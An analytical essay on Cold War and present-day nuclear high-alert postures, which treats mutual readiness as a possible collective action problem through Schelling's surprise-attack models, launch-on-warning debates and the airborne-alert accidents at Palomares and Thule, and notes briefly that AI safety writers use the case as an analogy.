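# Nuclear hair-trigger alert as a collective action problem, and what it shows about advanced AI

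## What high alert is and why it can be a collective action problem

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept much of their nuclear force on high alert, ready to launch within minutes of an order. Neither government wanted a nuclear war, but each kept its weapons ready because it feared that the other might destroy them before it could use them. This readiness also made it possible to launch missiles within minutes of a false warning, so it is usually thought to have made a war by mistake more likely. The United States and Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal, still keep part of their forces on high alert.

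AI safety writers, including Dan Hendrycks, now use hair-trigger alert as evidence that capable agents with acceptable goals can still cause an outcome none of them wants. Whether it is good evidence depends on details about the weapons and the timing, and on what kind of problem the two governments had.

### Weapons and flight times

The United States can deliver long-range nuclear weapons with land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts 400 land-based missiles, all Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each, in underground silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. There are 14 submarines with 20 missiles each, and the dozen or so normally in service account for around 1,000 warheads. The bombers are 20 B-2s and 74 B-52Hs, which can also carry conventional weapons.

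These weapons differ in how vulnerable they are. Silos do not move, so an enemy knows where they are and can hit them with accurate enough missiles. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and American policy reviews treat them as the most survivable part of the force. Bombers on a runway are easy targets, but they can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false, whereas missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

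Strategists worry about a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. The protection against it is a second-strike force, which consists of weapons that would survive the attack and could retaliate. A government that is sure of its second-strike force can wait before responding to a suspected attack. Without that confidence, it has to consider how little time it would have to launch its weapons before they were destroyed.

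A country under nuclear missile attack would have little time to respond. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress on where to base a new missile, estimated that Soviet land-based missiles would take about half an hour to reach the American silo fields. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could reach the central United States in 8 to 15 minutes and Washington in 5 to 10. The geography has not changed since the Cold War, and a more recent Congressional Research Service briefing on the president's launch authority still uses 30 minutes for missiles from Russia and about half that for missiles launched at sea.

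The fullest public account of what has to happen in that half hour is *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* by Blair (2007), a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the posture. Crews at the warning centre have three minutes from the first sensor data to say whether a threat looks real. If it does, an emergency conference brings in the president, and an officer briefs him on the attack and his options in about 30 seconds. He then has about 12 minutes to decide, though some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put this at under 10. Once the order reaches them, Minuteman crews need one to two minutes to check the codes, enter the war plan and turn their keys; submarine crews need about 12. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the order has to arrive a few minutes before the enemy warheads do, because the last missile must be clear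 of the silo field when the warheads explode.

### Being able to launch on warning, planning to, and having to

Launch on warning means launching in reply to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The alternative is riding out the attack, which means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding how to retaliate. (The 1981 study wrote of "launch under attack", a slightly wider idea: the missiles leave before the warheads aimed at them arrive, though submarine warheads may already have hit something else.)

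People who argue about launch on warning often talk past each other because the phrase covers an ability, a plan and a necessity.

To launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands, a country needs sensors, communications and missiles that are ready to go. The United States has this ability. Boese's *Nuclear Weapons Alert Status Debated* quotes a spokesman for Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of deployed American nuclear weapons, who confirmed in 2007 that the country's silo-based missiles could be launched before impact if the president ordered it.

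A plan goes further, because staff have written early launch into the options a president would see. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, launch on warning and launch under attack also entered the American war plan and official policy on using nuclear weapons during the Carter and Reagan administrations.

A country needs to launch on warning only if its forces could not retaliate any other way, and American governments have said for years that theirs could retaliate without it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that no rule obliges a president to launch when sensors indicate incoming missiles, and that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that presidents need not rely on launching on warning.

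The 1981 study shows what real reliance on a quick launch would have involved. One way to protect the new missile was to keep it in vulnerable silos and plan to launch it before Soviet warheads arrived. This was the cheapest option, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that launching immediately would sacrifice little or nothing in purely military terms. The drawbacks were political, because a president would have to decide within a few minutes using data from remote sensors, perhaps without knowing which targets the Soviets had spared, and with no time to try diplomacy. No safeguard could rule out launching when there was no attack or failing to launch when there was one.

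Officially, then, the United States can launch before incoming warheads land and has a plan to do so, but does not need to. The best reason to doubt this concerns the command system more than the missiles. Blair quotes General George Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces in the early 1990s and thought the system "powerfully biased" a president towards launching before the first warhead landed. Warheads on Washington could kill the people entitled to give the order and cut the lines that carry it, so even a president with perfectly safe submarines might feel that he had to decide immediately. In 1997 General Joseph Ralston, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the same point to argue against expecting much from de-alerting, which means making reversible changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a weapon. He thought slower missiles would not remove the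 pressure to get an order out before impact. This evidence is testimony rather than measurement, but both men knew the system, and what they say fits the flight times. The Congressional Research Service also records the opposite view, that a president can always choose to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

### The quarrel over "hair-trigger"

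Critics call this hair-trigger alert, a phrase officials dislike. In October 2007, after New Zealand drafted a United Nations resolution asking nuclear states to lower their alert levels, the American ambassador Christina Rocca replied that US forces "are not and have never been" on hair-trigger alert. New Zealand changed the wording to "high alert status", and 124 countries voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain and France voted against it.

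Officials object to the phrase "hair trigger". General Eugene Habiger, a former head of Strategic Command, told Boese that it suggests a device that goes off at a light touch, whereas American weapons fire only after a "very deliberate process". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Hair-Trigger and Launch-on-Warning* notes that the military prefers "prompt launch" or "ready alert". Habiger seems to be right on the narrow point. Launch officers have to go through codes, locked safes and two-person procedures before a launch, and a warning on a screen doesn't oblige anyone to fire.

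The critics worry about mistaken launches, in which the president gives a valid order because he believes a false warning of attack. Gronlund (2015), in *U.S. Plays Word Games in Statement about Alert Level of Nuclear Weapons*, pointed out that locks and codes guard against accidental and unauthorised launches but not against mistaken ones. In a mistaken launch, the missiles would go even though every safeguard had worked as intended. For Blair, the rush of checklists and deadlines was what made the alert a hair-trigger one. Critics can also point out that George W. Bush used the phrase as a presidential candidate in 2000, when he called for taking as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status".

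Blair did overstate the numbers. He wrote that the American posture was geared to fire thousands of weapons within minutes, but he counted 1,382 American warheads, and the total reaches "thousands" only with the 1,272 Russian ones included. Lewis's position in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) seems sensible. He doubted that the phrase "hair-trigger alert" helped anyone, but thought Blair was entirely right to worry about how commanders perform under great stress. "High alert" describes the same readiness without prejudging how easily it goes wrong.

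### Collective action problems and the security dilemma

A collective action problem is a situation in which the parties' individually sensible choices lead to a result that all of them like less than one they could have had. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* describes intelligent agents who each act rationally in their own interest and together produce what none of them wants. People tend to forget that the choices must have been sensible, given what the others were doing. A bad result that comes from poor judgment is not a collective action problem.

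Game theorists describe that second half with the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. If two countries on alert are in equilibrium, neither can improve its position by standing down while the other stays on alert, even though both could gain by standing down together.

The security dilemma might push them into such a position. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and provoke a reply. The Office of Technology Assessment studied one example, a proposal to put the new missiles on large aircraft that could scatter in a crisis to avoid destruction. The aircraft would also scatter before an attack, and the office warned that the Soviets might mistake one for the other. A silo missile on alert has the same ambiguity. It can launch in two minutes either to escape a first strike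 or to begin one, and the other government cannot tell which its owner intends. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling modelled how the two sides' fears of attack can feed each other.

Some defensive steps intensify the rivalry more than others. Another proposal was to shuffle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets could not hit them all. The study estimated that the scheme would need about 8,250 shelters by 1990 if the Soviet build-up continued. Missiles on submarines gave the Soviets no such reason to build more warheads, because to threaten them the Soviets would have had to get better at hunting submarines, which looked unpromising.

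### Three games

Three standard games show that the same choices can pose different underlying problems. Each side either stands down (makes its weapons slower to launch) or stays on alert. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first and the Soviet ranking second.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The name comes from a story about two suspects, held separately, who each gain by informing on the other.

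| Prisoner's dilemma | Soviet Union stands down | Soviet Union stays on alert |
|---|---|---|
| United States stands down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States stays on alert | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States prefers to stay on alert whether the Soviet Union stands down (4 against 3) or stays on alert (2 against 1). The Soviet Union reasons the same way, so both stay on alert and get 2, although both would get 3 if they stood down. Trust does not help, because a side that was certain the other would stand down would still prefer to stay on alert. Enforcement does help. If we treat the numbers as amounts and fine whoever stays on alert two points, the 4 becomes a 2 and the 2 becomes a 0, so standing down is better whatever the other side does. In practice, this requires an agreement with inspections and a penalty large enough to make standing down the better choice.

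In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best and prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

| Assurance game | Soviet Union stands down | Soviet Union stays on alert |
|---|---|---|
| United States stands down | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States stays on alert | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one with both sides down and one with both on alert, and the two governments can stay in the bad one for decades just because each doubts that the other will stand down. The remedy is reassurance, and the amount needed depends on the payoffs. Suppose the United States believes that the Soviet Union will stand down with probability *p*. Standing down is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and staying on alert is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so standing down is better when *p* is above one half. But these payoffs make being caught unready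 by a nuclear attack only one point worse than mutual alert, when it is really far worse. If that payoff is −10 instead of 1, the United States needs to be more than 92 percent sure that the Soviet Union will stand down. With stakes this high, two governments that both want to stand down may never do so.

In chicken, whose name comes from two drivers heading straight at each other, the worst result of all is for neither to give way.

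| Chicken | Soviet Union stands down | Soviet Union stays on alert |
|---|---|---|
| United States stands down | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| United States stays on alert | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If mutual alert is so dangerous that each side would rather stand down alone than have both stay on alert, it is not an equilibrium. The problem ends if either side stands down, but both may hold out in the hope that the other will go first.

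Which table fits depends mostly on what a country gains from being the only one on alert. If it gains a real chance to disarm its rival, the prisoner's dilemma fits reasonably well. If the rival's submarines would survive and retaliate, that chance is worth very little, and the assurance game seems to fit better.

### The familiar claim, taken apart

The claim that high alert trapped two unwilling governments is really three claims, and they can fail separately.

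1. High alert raised the chance of nuclear war.
2. Nobody wanted that war.
3. Each side had good reason to stay on alert, given what the other was doing.

False alarms alone don't show that high alert made war more likely, because alert may also have made a deliberate attack less likely. Strategic Command told Boese that missiles able to respond rapidly complicate an opponent's plans for a pre-emptive strike. If that is right, alert raised the overall chance of war only if the added risk of error outweighed the deterrence.

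An inadvertent war is one that follows from error, false warning or escalation and that no government chose in advance, so by definition nobody wanted it. But a government can dislike a war and still knowingly accept some risk of it to deter its enemy. A government that did so was making a tradeoff, perhaps a bad one, and it is less clear that it faced a collective action problem.

The claim about good reasons is the shakiest, and the collective action reading depends on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* (2014) argued that taking American silo missiles off alert would reduce the danger immediately, and that submarines would still deter any first strike. If that is true, and was also true during the Cold War, the United States would have been safer standing down whatever Moscow did, and none of the three tables applies, because staying on alert was simply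 a mistake. The group added that an American move would encourage Russia to follow, but its main argument does not depend on Russia's response.

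## The 1950s: vulnerable bombers and Schelling's model of mutual fear

American planners first put bombers on alert to protect them. In the mid-1950s the country's nuclear force was almost entirely aircraft, and the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that flew them, kept them on a small number of airfields. Albert Wohlstetter led a group at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force, that studied how exposed these bombers were. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the ideas behind nuclear strategy, the group's report of September 1956 recommended sheltering and dispersing the bombers. But it held that the best protection was to get them into the air within minutes of an alarm. The Gaither Committee, a panel that advised the National Security Council in 1957, wanted them ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the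 base.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, so the launch made a surprise attack seem much closer. By then the head of the Strategic Air Command was already putting up to a third of his bombers on 15-minute alert.

### Wohlstetter's argument

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a country with nuclear weapons could still be vulnerable to nuclear attack. Many people in the West thought it was safe because no sane enemy would risk retaliation. But an attacker would aim at the bombers first, so deterrence depended on how many would survive, receive an order, get through the defences and reach their targets. Wohlstetter called this the ability to strike second, and thought the US government had confused it with the ability to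 strike first. After Sputnik, the government sped up its bomber and missile programmes, although a larger force on the same exposed bases would mostly give the Soviets more to destroy.

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood in ten separate and very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack directed at it was around one in a million. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers might cost $500 million over five years, and a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

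He thought that even if Soviet leaders did not want a war, striking first might in some circumstances look to them like the smaller risk, for example if they were losing a limited war or feared an American attack. He also warned against weapons that could attack but could not survive an attack. The United States was about to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces. He thought that placing such vulnerable missiles close to the enemy would suggest an intention to strike first, and so tend to provoke the war they were meant to deter.

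McDonnell (2017), in *Bolts from the Blue, Monsters Under the Bed*, points out that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviets were much more capable than they were. Wohlstetter's reasoning about vulnerable bases doesn't depend on this assumption, but his sense of urgency does.

### The trouble with ground alert

Bombers on ground alert wait on the runway with crews close by and take off when a warning comes. Wohlstetter thought this would work well against an attack by bombers, which would take hours to arrive and have to cross a line of radars. He expected it to work much less well against long-range missiles and very poorly against missiles launched from the sea, so he treated alert as one measure among several.

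The 1956 report had already identified the other drawback. Reacting to ambiguous evidence means reacting to false alarms, but ignoring it risks missing a real attack. Wohlstetter's group proposed a procedure called fail-safe, which the Strategic Air Command adopted. On a warning, the bombers would take off and fly to a set point, then continue to their targets only if they received a further order. Without one, they would turn back, so a radio failure could not send them to attack.

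Fail-safe protected against an American mistake, but Soviet officers watching their radars could not tell a precautionary flight from an attack. When the National Security Council heard about the procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for an attack and launch their own weapons. That month Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described a worse case to reporters. If Soviet bombers took off on a warning just as an American fleet set out by mistake, each fleet might see the other over the Arctic and conclude that war had begun.

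### A game in which nobody wants to attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, then a Yale economist on leave in London, tried to work out whether two rational governments could go to war because each feared the other's fear. He reprinted the paper as chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Schelling starts with a burglary. A homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the owner is about to shoot, or that the owner expects him to shoot. Either belief would give him a reason to shoot first. It seems that a small initial fear could grow as each man considers what the other expects, until one of them fires.

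To test this, Schelling wrote the problem as a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning and gets 0 on average. These numbers are amounts, unlike the rankings in the earlier tables, so they can be averaged. In his main example, *h* is 0.5.

| Surprise attack | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union attacks |
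|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| United States attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game. Even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, so neither side has a reason to attack unless it expects to be attacked. Schelling assumed that two sensible players who both saw this would hold back.

He then assumed that each side has some probability *P* of attacking even though it should not. He did not specify the cause. The leaders might be irrational, they might secretly value victory more than the table shows, or somebody might launch the force by mistake. Both sides know both probabilities.

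Suppose the Soviet Union intends to hold back but will attack anyway with probability *P*. If the United States holds back, it gets 1 when the Soviets keep to their intention and −*h* when they don't, so holding back is worth

(1 − *P*) − *Ph*.

If the United States attacks, it gets *h* when the Soviets hold back and 0 when they attack too, so attacking is worth

(1 − *P*)*h*, or *h* − *Ph*.

The term −*Ph* appears in both expressions and drops out of the comparison. Holding back is better as long as 1 − *P* is greater than *h*, which gives Schelling's condition:

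*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, the United States should hold back as long as the chance of an irrational Soviet attack is below one half. Its own chance of attacking irrationally does not affect this choice, because such an attack would happen whatever it decided, but it does affect what the game is worth. If both sides mean to hold back and *P* is 0.2 for each, the probability that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each side is as likely to gain from a one-sided attack as to lose from one, so these outcomes cancel out and joint restraint is worth 0.64 to each side. Attacking a side that means to hold back is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

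| Chance of irrational attack on each side | Both choose to hold back | Attack a side that chooses to hold back | Hold back against a side that chooses to attack | Both choose to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

At 0.2 the game is still an assurance game, though the payoff from mutual restraint is lower. At 0.8 it is a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking is now better whatever the other side chooses (0.1 against 0.04, and 0 against −0.1), so both sides attack and get nothing. Both governments still prefer peace to victory. The two rows differ only in how likely each side is to attack when it should not.

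One unreliable side is enough to cause this. If the Soviet figure is 0.8 and the American one 0.2, the United States has good reason not to trust the Soviet Union. Joint restraint is worth −0.14 to the United States and attacking is worth 0.1, so it attacks. The Soviet Union can work this out and attacks as well, although joint restraint would have given it 0.46.

Hardly anyone thought the chance of an irrational attack was as high as one half, but that limit comes from payoffs in which a side loses only as much by being struck first as it gains by striking first. Schelling's general rule compares the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from failing to attack when the other side is about to. If the loss from being struck first were 5 instead of 0.5, and everything else stayed the same, the limit would fall from 50 percent to about 9. Protecting the weapons raises the limit. If neither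 side could gain or lose more than 0.1 by surprise, it would be 90 percent. In Schelling's terms, this is Wohlstetter's case for a second-strike force, because a country whose forces will survive an attack can tolerate a much less trustworthy opponent.

### Why fear of fear adds nothing here

The two probabilities did not push each other up, although Schelling had expected them to. Below the limit, both sides hold back and the danger stays at the level set by the two original probabilities, while above it both attack. The game has no middle region in which each side's worry about the other's worries raises a 20 percent risk to 30 percent.

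Suppose *P* is 0.2 on both sides and the limit is 0.5. The Soviets would attack in self-defence only if they thought an American attack likely enough, and they know that the American figure is 0.2, which is below the limit. The United States knows that they know this, so it doesn't expect them to attack in self-defence. The same reasoning applies with the sides reversed, and a longer chain of "he thinks I think" gives neither side a reason to attack in self-defence.

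The result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides know both figures. In the 1950s neither government knew how likely the other was to attack by mistake, and they had few ways of finding out. Schelling made this assumption deliberately, because without it he would have needed a separate guess for what each side thought the other thought, with nothing to connect the guesses. He showed that two calculating governments with good information would not frighten each other into a war, but his model doesn't rule this out for badly informed governments.

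He tried a second version in which the sides take turns. At each turn a player can attack or wait, and has a small chance of attacking irrationally. If that chance is *P* at each turn, the chance of at least one irrational attack over *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. At 5 percent a turn, this reaches 49 percent after 13 turns and 51 percent after 14, which passes the limit of 0.5. A player who sees 14 or more enemy turns ahead should therefore attack immediately, even though the risk on each turn is small. The other player knows this too, so whoever has the first turn uses it to attack.

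The danger here comes entirely from real opportunities for something to go wrong. Schelling checked this by dividing a fixed total risk among more and more turns, and the outcome did not change. Adding turns therefore makes no difference if they are only further rounds of suspicion, but it makes a long standoff much worse than a short one if each turn is another year in which an accident could happen. Taken literally, the turn-taking game implies that two governments facing a long standoff with a steady risk should fight at the start, which seems a good reason not to take it literally. However, a government whose forces can survive an attack would have a much higher limit. If that limit were 90 percent, the same 5 percent risk per turn would take 45 turns to pass it.

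### Warning systems that make mistakes

Schelling thought he knew why the encounter with the burglar still feels as though it should escalate gradually. A frightened man's hand shakes, and he becomes a little more likely to shoot without deciding to. The other man sees this and gets more nervous himself. The first game couldn't include this because the players could only choose to attack or hold back. The remaining question was whether a rational government could ever behave like a nervous man.

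Schelling found the answer in warning systems. A radar can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so the country does nothing and loses its bombers, or it can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, so the country "retaliates" against an enemy that has done nothing. Better equipment reduces both errors, but with the same equipment, a government that requires less evidence before reacting will miss fewer attacks and act on more false alarms. A government that fears an attack will therefore rationally require less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake even though it never decides to attack.

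Schelling called the chance of recognising a real attack *R* and the chance of attacking on a false alarm *B*, and assumed that *B* rises with *R*. Each side observes how dangerous the other currently is and chooses the balance between *R* and *B* that is best for itself. It should keep making its system more sensitive until the extra protection no longer outweighs the extra risk of a mistake.

His formula shows how strongly fear affects that balance. These examples assume that *h* is 0.5 and that each warning system catches 80 percent of attacks. If the other side has a 2 percent chance of attacking, the United States should accept about 0.011 percentage points of extra false-alarm risk for one more percentage point of reliability. If the other side's chance is 10 percent, it should accept about 0.06, more than five times as much. Schelling gave the formula but not these figures. The Soviet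 Union makes the same calculation about the United States, which is now more likely to attack because of a false alarm.

Schelling gave no numerical example of the two sides reacting to each other. The following one is invented and uses straight lines in place of his equations. Let each side's chance of attacking on a false alarm be

*B* = *a* + *m* × (the other side's *B*).

Here *a* is the chance it would have if it faced no danger of a mistaken attack from the other side, and *m* measures how strongly it reacts to that danger. If both sides have the same *a* and *m*, they settle where *B* = *a* + *mB*, which means that

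*B* = *a*/(1 − *m*).

| Strength of reaction, *m* | Where each side settles if *a* = 0.01 | Chance that neither attacks on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 98 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 96 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 81 percent |

With *m* at 0.5, each side's risk starts at 0.01, moves to 0.015 after it sees the other's risk, then to 0.0175, and keeps rising by smaller steps towards 0.02. With *m* at 0.9, the steps shrink so slowly that the risk ends up ten times as high as it began. At that value of *m*, a crisis that added one percentage point to *a* on both sides would add ten points to *B*. If *m* is 1 or more, the risks keep rising as long as the equation applies.

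This is the "multiplier" that was missing from the first game. The two sides settle as long as the product of their reactions is below 1, so one government can overreact if the other is calm enough. For example, if one has an *m* of 1.5 and the other 0.5, they settle at 0.10 and 0.06.

Schelling qualified this by noting that a more alert enemy is more dangerous but also harder to catch by surprise, so the other side would suffer more if it attacked by mistake. This gives it a reason to be more careful about false alarms, and in some cases that caution could outweigh the added danger. He thought one side's risk would usually, but not always, rise with the other's.

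The two sides don't have to be short-sighted to reach this bad result. In the version above, each reacts to the other's current setting without foreseeing that the other will react in turn. But Schelling also considered two governments that know each other's equipment and choose their settings without seeing each other's choice. The settings where the first process stops are also an equilibrium of this second game.

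It is still a bad result for both. Each side ignores the danger that its own sensitivity creates for the other, much as a factory ignores the cost of its smoke to the neighbours. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, and Schelling identified this as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides were otherwise equally likely to attack, and had to have identical systems, the best bargain for both would be to have no warning systems at all. (This holds only if surprise attack is worth less than peace. If it is worth more, some warning is needed to make attacking unattractive.)

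This makes high alert more complicated than any one of the three standard games. The choice of whether to attack can be an assurance game, in which both governments are content to hold back, while the choice of how quickly to react to a warning is a prisoner's dilemma that makes both more dangerous. Reassurance about intentions would not fully solve the second problem, because a government certain that its rival would never choose to attack would still have to guard against the rival's mistakes.

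### Making the enemy safer

An agreement to wait for better evidence would be very hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot see how long a president will wait to be sure. If one side breaks the agreement, the other may find out only when the missiles arrive. Schelling concluded that the two sides would do better to bargain about equipment, such as radars, which inspectors can count.

Both sides could improve their warning systems so that each misses fewer attacks without acting on more false alarms. The richer side might even pay for the poorer side's system, because it gains from having an enemy that does not panic. Schelling compared this to two partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since they cannot do business otherwise. But Schelling warned that some improvements would lead each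 side to choose a setting with more false alarms than before.

A side can also gain by visibly giving up its ability to attack by surprise. Suppose the Soviet chance of irrational attack is 0.6 and the American chance is 0.2, with *h* at 0.5. Attacking is worth 0.2 to the United States and joint restraint 0.12, so the United States attacks. The Soviets expect this and attack too, and both get 0. Now suppose the United States could not surprise the Soviets. Attacking would be worth 0 to it and joint restraint 0.08, so it would hold back. The Soviets would know this, and both sides would be better off, because the United States would no longer have the ability that gave the Soviets a reason to attack.

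This is among the most useful results in the paper, because neither side has to trust the other's promises. But a government that weakens its own ability to attack gets none of the benefit unless the other side can see that it has done so.

### How "stability" entered nuclear strategy

Schelling called a system stable if the two sides' reactions bring it back to rest after a disturbance, and explosive if they drive it further away. Before he studied nuclear weapons, he had built models of national income in the tradition of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and Wilson argues that he took the idea from them. In those models, an injection of investment raises income, which raises spending, which raises income again, and the economist has to work out whether the process settles. Schelling applied the same test to nuclear fear and kept the word "multiplier".

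The resemblance is close, and Wilson supports the connection with Schelling's early papers. The inference is good but unconfirmed, because Schelling never recognised the connection, even when Wilson asked him about it.

In Wilson's chronology, Wohlstetter and Schelling borrowed from each other. The usual story is that Wohlstetter discovered that vulnerable forces were dangerous and Schelling built on his work. Schelling wrote the 1958 paper in London, apparently without knowing RAND's work on second-strike forces. The word "stability" appeared in Wohlstetter's lecture notes the month after Schelling's first draft circulated. In September 1958 Wohlstetter began a sentence in his manuscript with "The balance is unstable", crossed out "unstable", and went on to say that it took ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". Schelling then came to RAND and borrowed in return. By December he was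 saying that the situation was stable when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that historians still disagree about who had the idea first.

Within a year, the word had come to describe both how two governments react to each other's readiness and whether their weapons would survive. The second meaning took over, probably because shelters and submarines are much easier to plan for than reactions. But the two meanings are different, since a country with perfectly safe submarines could still react nervously to every alarm.

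In chapter 10 of the book, Schelling drew some conclusions from the second meaning that sounded odd to supporters of disarmament. A weapon that can only destroy cities is defensive, because its owner gains nothing by using it first, while an accurate weapon that can destroy missiles is dangerous. A treaty that limits missiles may also be safer with a high limit than a low one, because the larger the forces, the more an attacker would have to cheat to win. Suppose each side needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker then needs a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800.

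### The historians' objection

Gavin, a historian writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, thinks Schelling and his colleagues misread the past. They feared surprise attack, accidental war and arms races because they believed these had caused the world wars. Gavin calls the historical support for their view "thin".

His main examples are Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the First World War. The Japanese attack in December 1941 surprised the American fleet, but both governments already understood that war was very likely, because the Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan leave China and abandon its gains in Southeast Asia. Most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices, whereas strategists of Schelling's generation thought that the mobilisation timetables of July 1914 had forced Europe into a war nobody wanted. Britain and France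 had an intense naval arms race in the mid-nineteenth century without going to war with each other.

Gavin also finds that relations between the superpowers did not follow the stability of the nuclear balance. The two countries reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage and the balance was unstable by Schelling's standards. Relations got worse in the 1970s, after arms control treaties had supposedly made the balance stable. Schelling wanted to reduce the risk of inadvertent war but also recommended exploiting that risk to pressure Moscow, which Gavin sees as a contradiction.

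These are strong objections to the belief that military technology is the usual cause of war. If governments mostly fight over political disputes, then settling the dispute over Berlin may have done more for safety than any adjustment to the warning system. Schelling's model leaves out such disputes. It assumes that two armed sides fear each other, without explaining why.

They do less damage to the model itself, which is conditional. If a surprise attack brings an advantage and warning systems make mistakes, each side's precautions can increase the danger to both. A different account of 1914 doesn't change the algebra. Earlier wars are also not a very good test of the model, because no government before the nuclear age could hope to disarm a great power within half an hour, or had to decide in minutes whether a radar signal was real. Gavin grants that the fear was understandable in the 1950s,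 when Pearl Harbor was recent and no satellites could show what the other side was doing.

History matters much more for the size of the effect. Schelling showed that mutual alertness could multiply a small risk, but he had no measurement of how strongly either government reacted to the other's readiness. In the linear example, the strength of this reaction alone determines whether a 1 percent risk becomes 2 percent or 10 percent.

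## 1960 to 1973: bombers on constant alert and the Cuban missile crisis

By the end of 1961 the Strategic Air Command could have half of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. Its goal under Eisenhower had been a third, and Kennedy raised this to half before the command had reached it. Fryklund (1962) wrote in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a *Washington Star* report, that some of the command's own officers doubted it could reach half. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues explain in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* that 15 minutes became the standard for bombers waiting on the ground because the new missile-warning radars could give close to that much notice of missiles coming over the Arctic.

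### Armed bombers in the air

A surprise attack might still catch the bombers on their runways, so General Thomas Power, the head of the command, also kept some of them in the air with nuclear weapons on board. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed* says up to a dozen were flying at any time. Air Force Magazine (2011) reports that crews had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961. Power announced the missions publicly that January, which made sense because bombers in the air deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes State Department memos from 1959 in which Canadian officials worried that armed American bombers overhead might set off a war.

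A bomber that stays up for 24 hours has to refuel in flight. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker above the Spanish coastal village of Palomares, and seven airmen died. Three of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs fell on land and one into the sea. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs that fell on land went off and scattered plutonium around the village, but there was no nuclear explosion. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, and the Navy needed nearly three months to recover the bomb from the sea.

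The Pentagon then cut the number of flights but did not end them. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The crew bailed out, and one of them died. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice, where the explosives in its bombs again spread plutonium. The Pentagon stopped the armed flights the next day.

The United States gave up the most accident-prone part of its alert posture without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. By then it had about a thousand Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 missile submarines, so it no longer needed bombers in the air to be sure of retaliating. This counts against the idea that neither side could safely relax on its own, though it fits the narrower idea that a country can relax once its second-strike force is secure.

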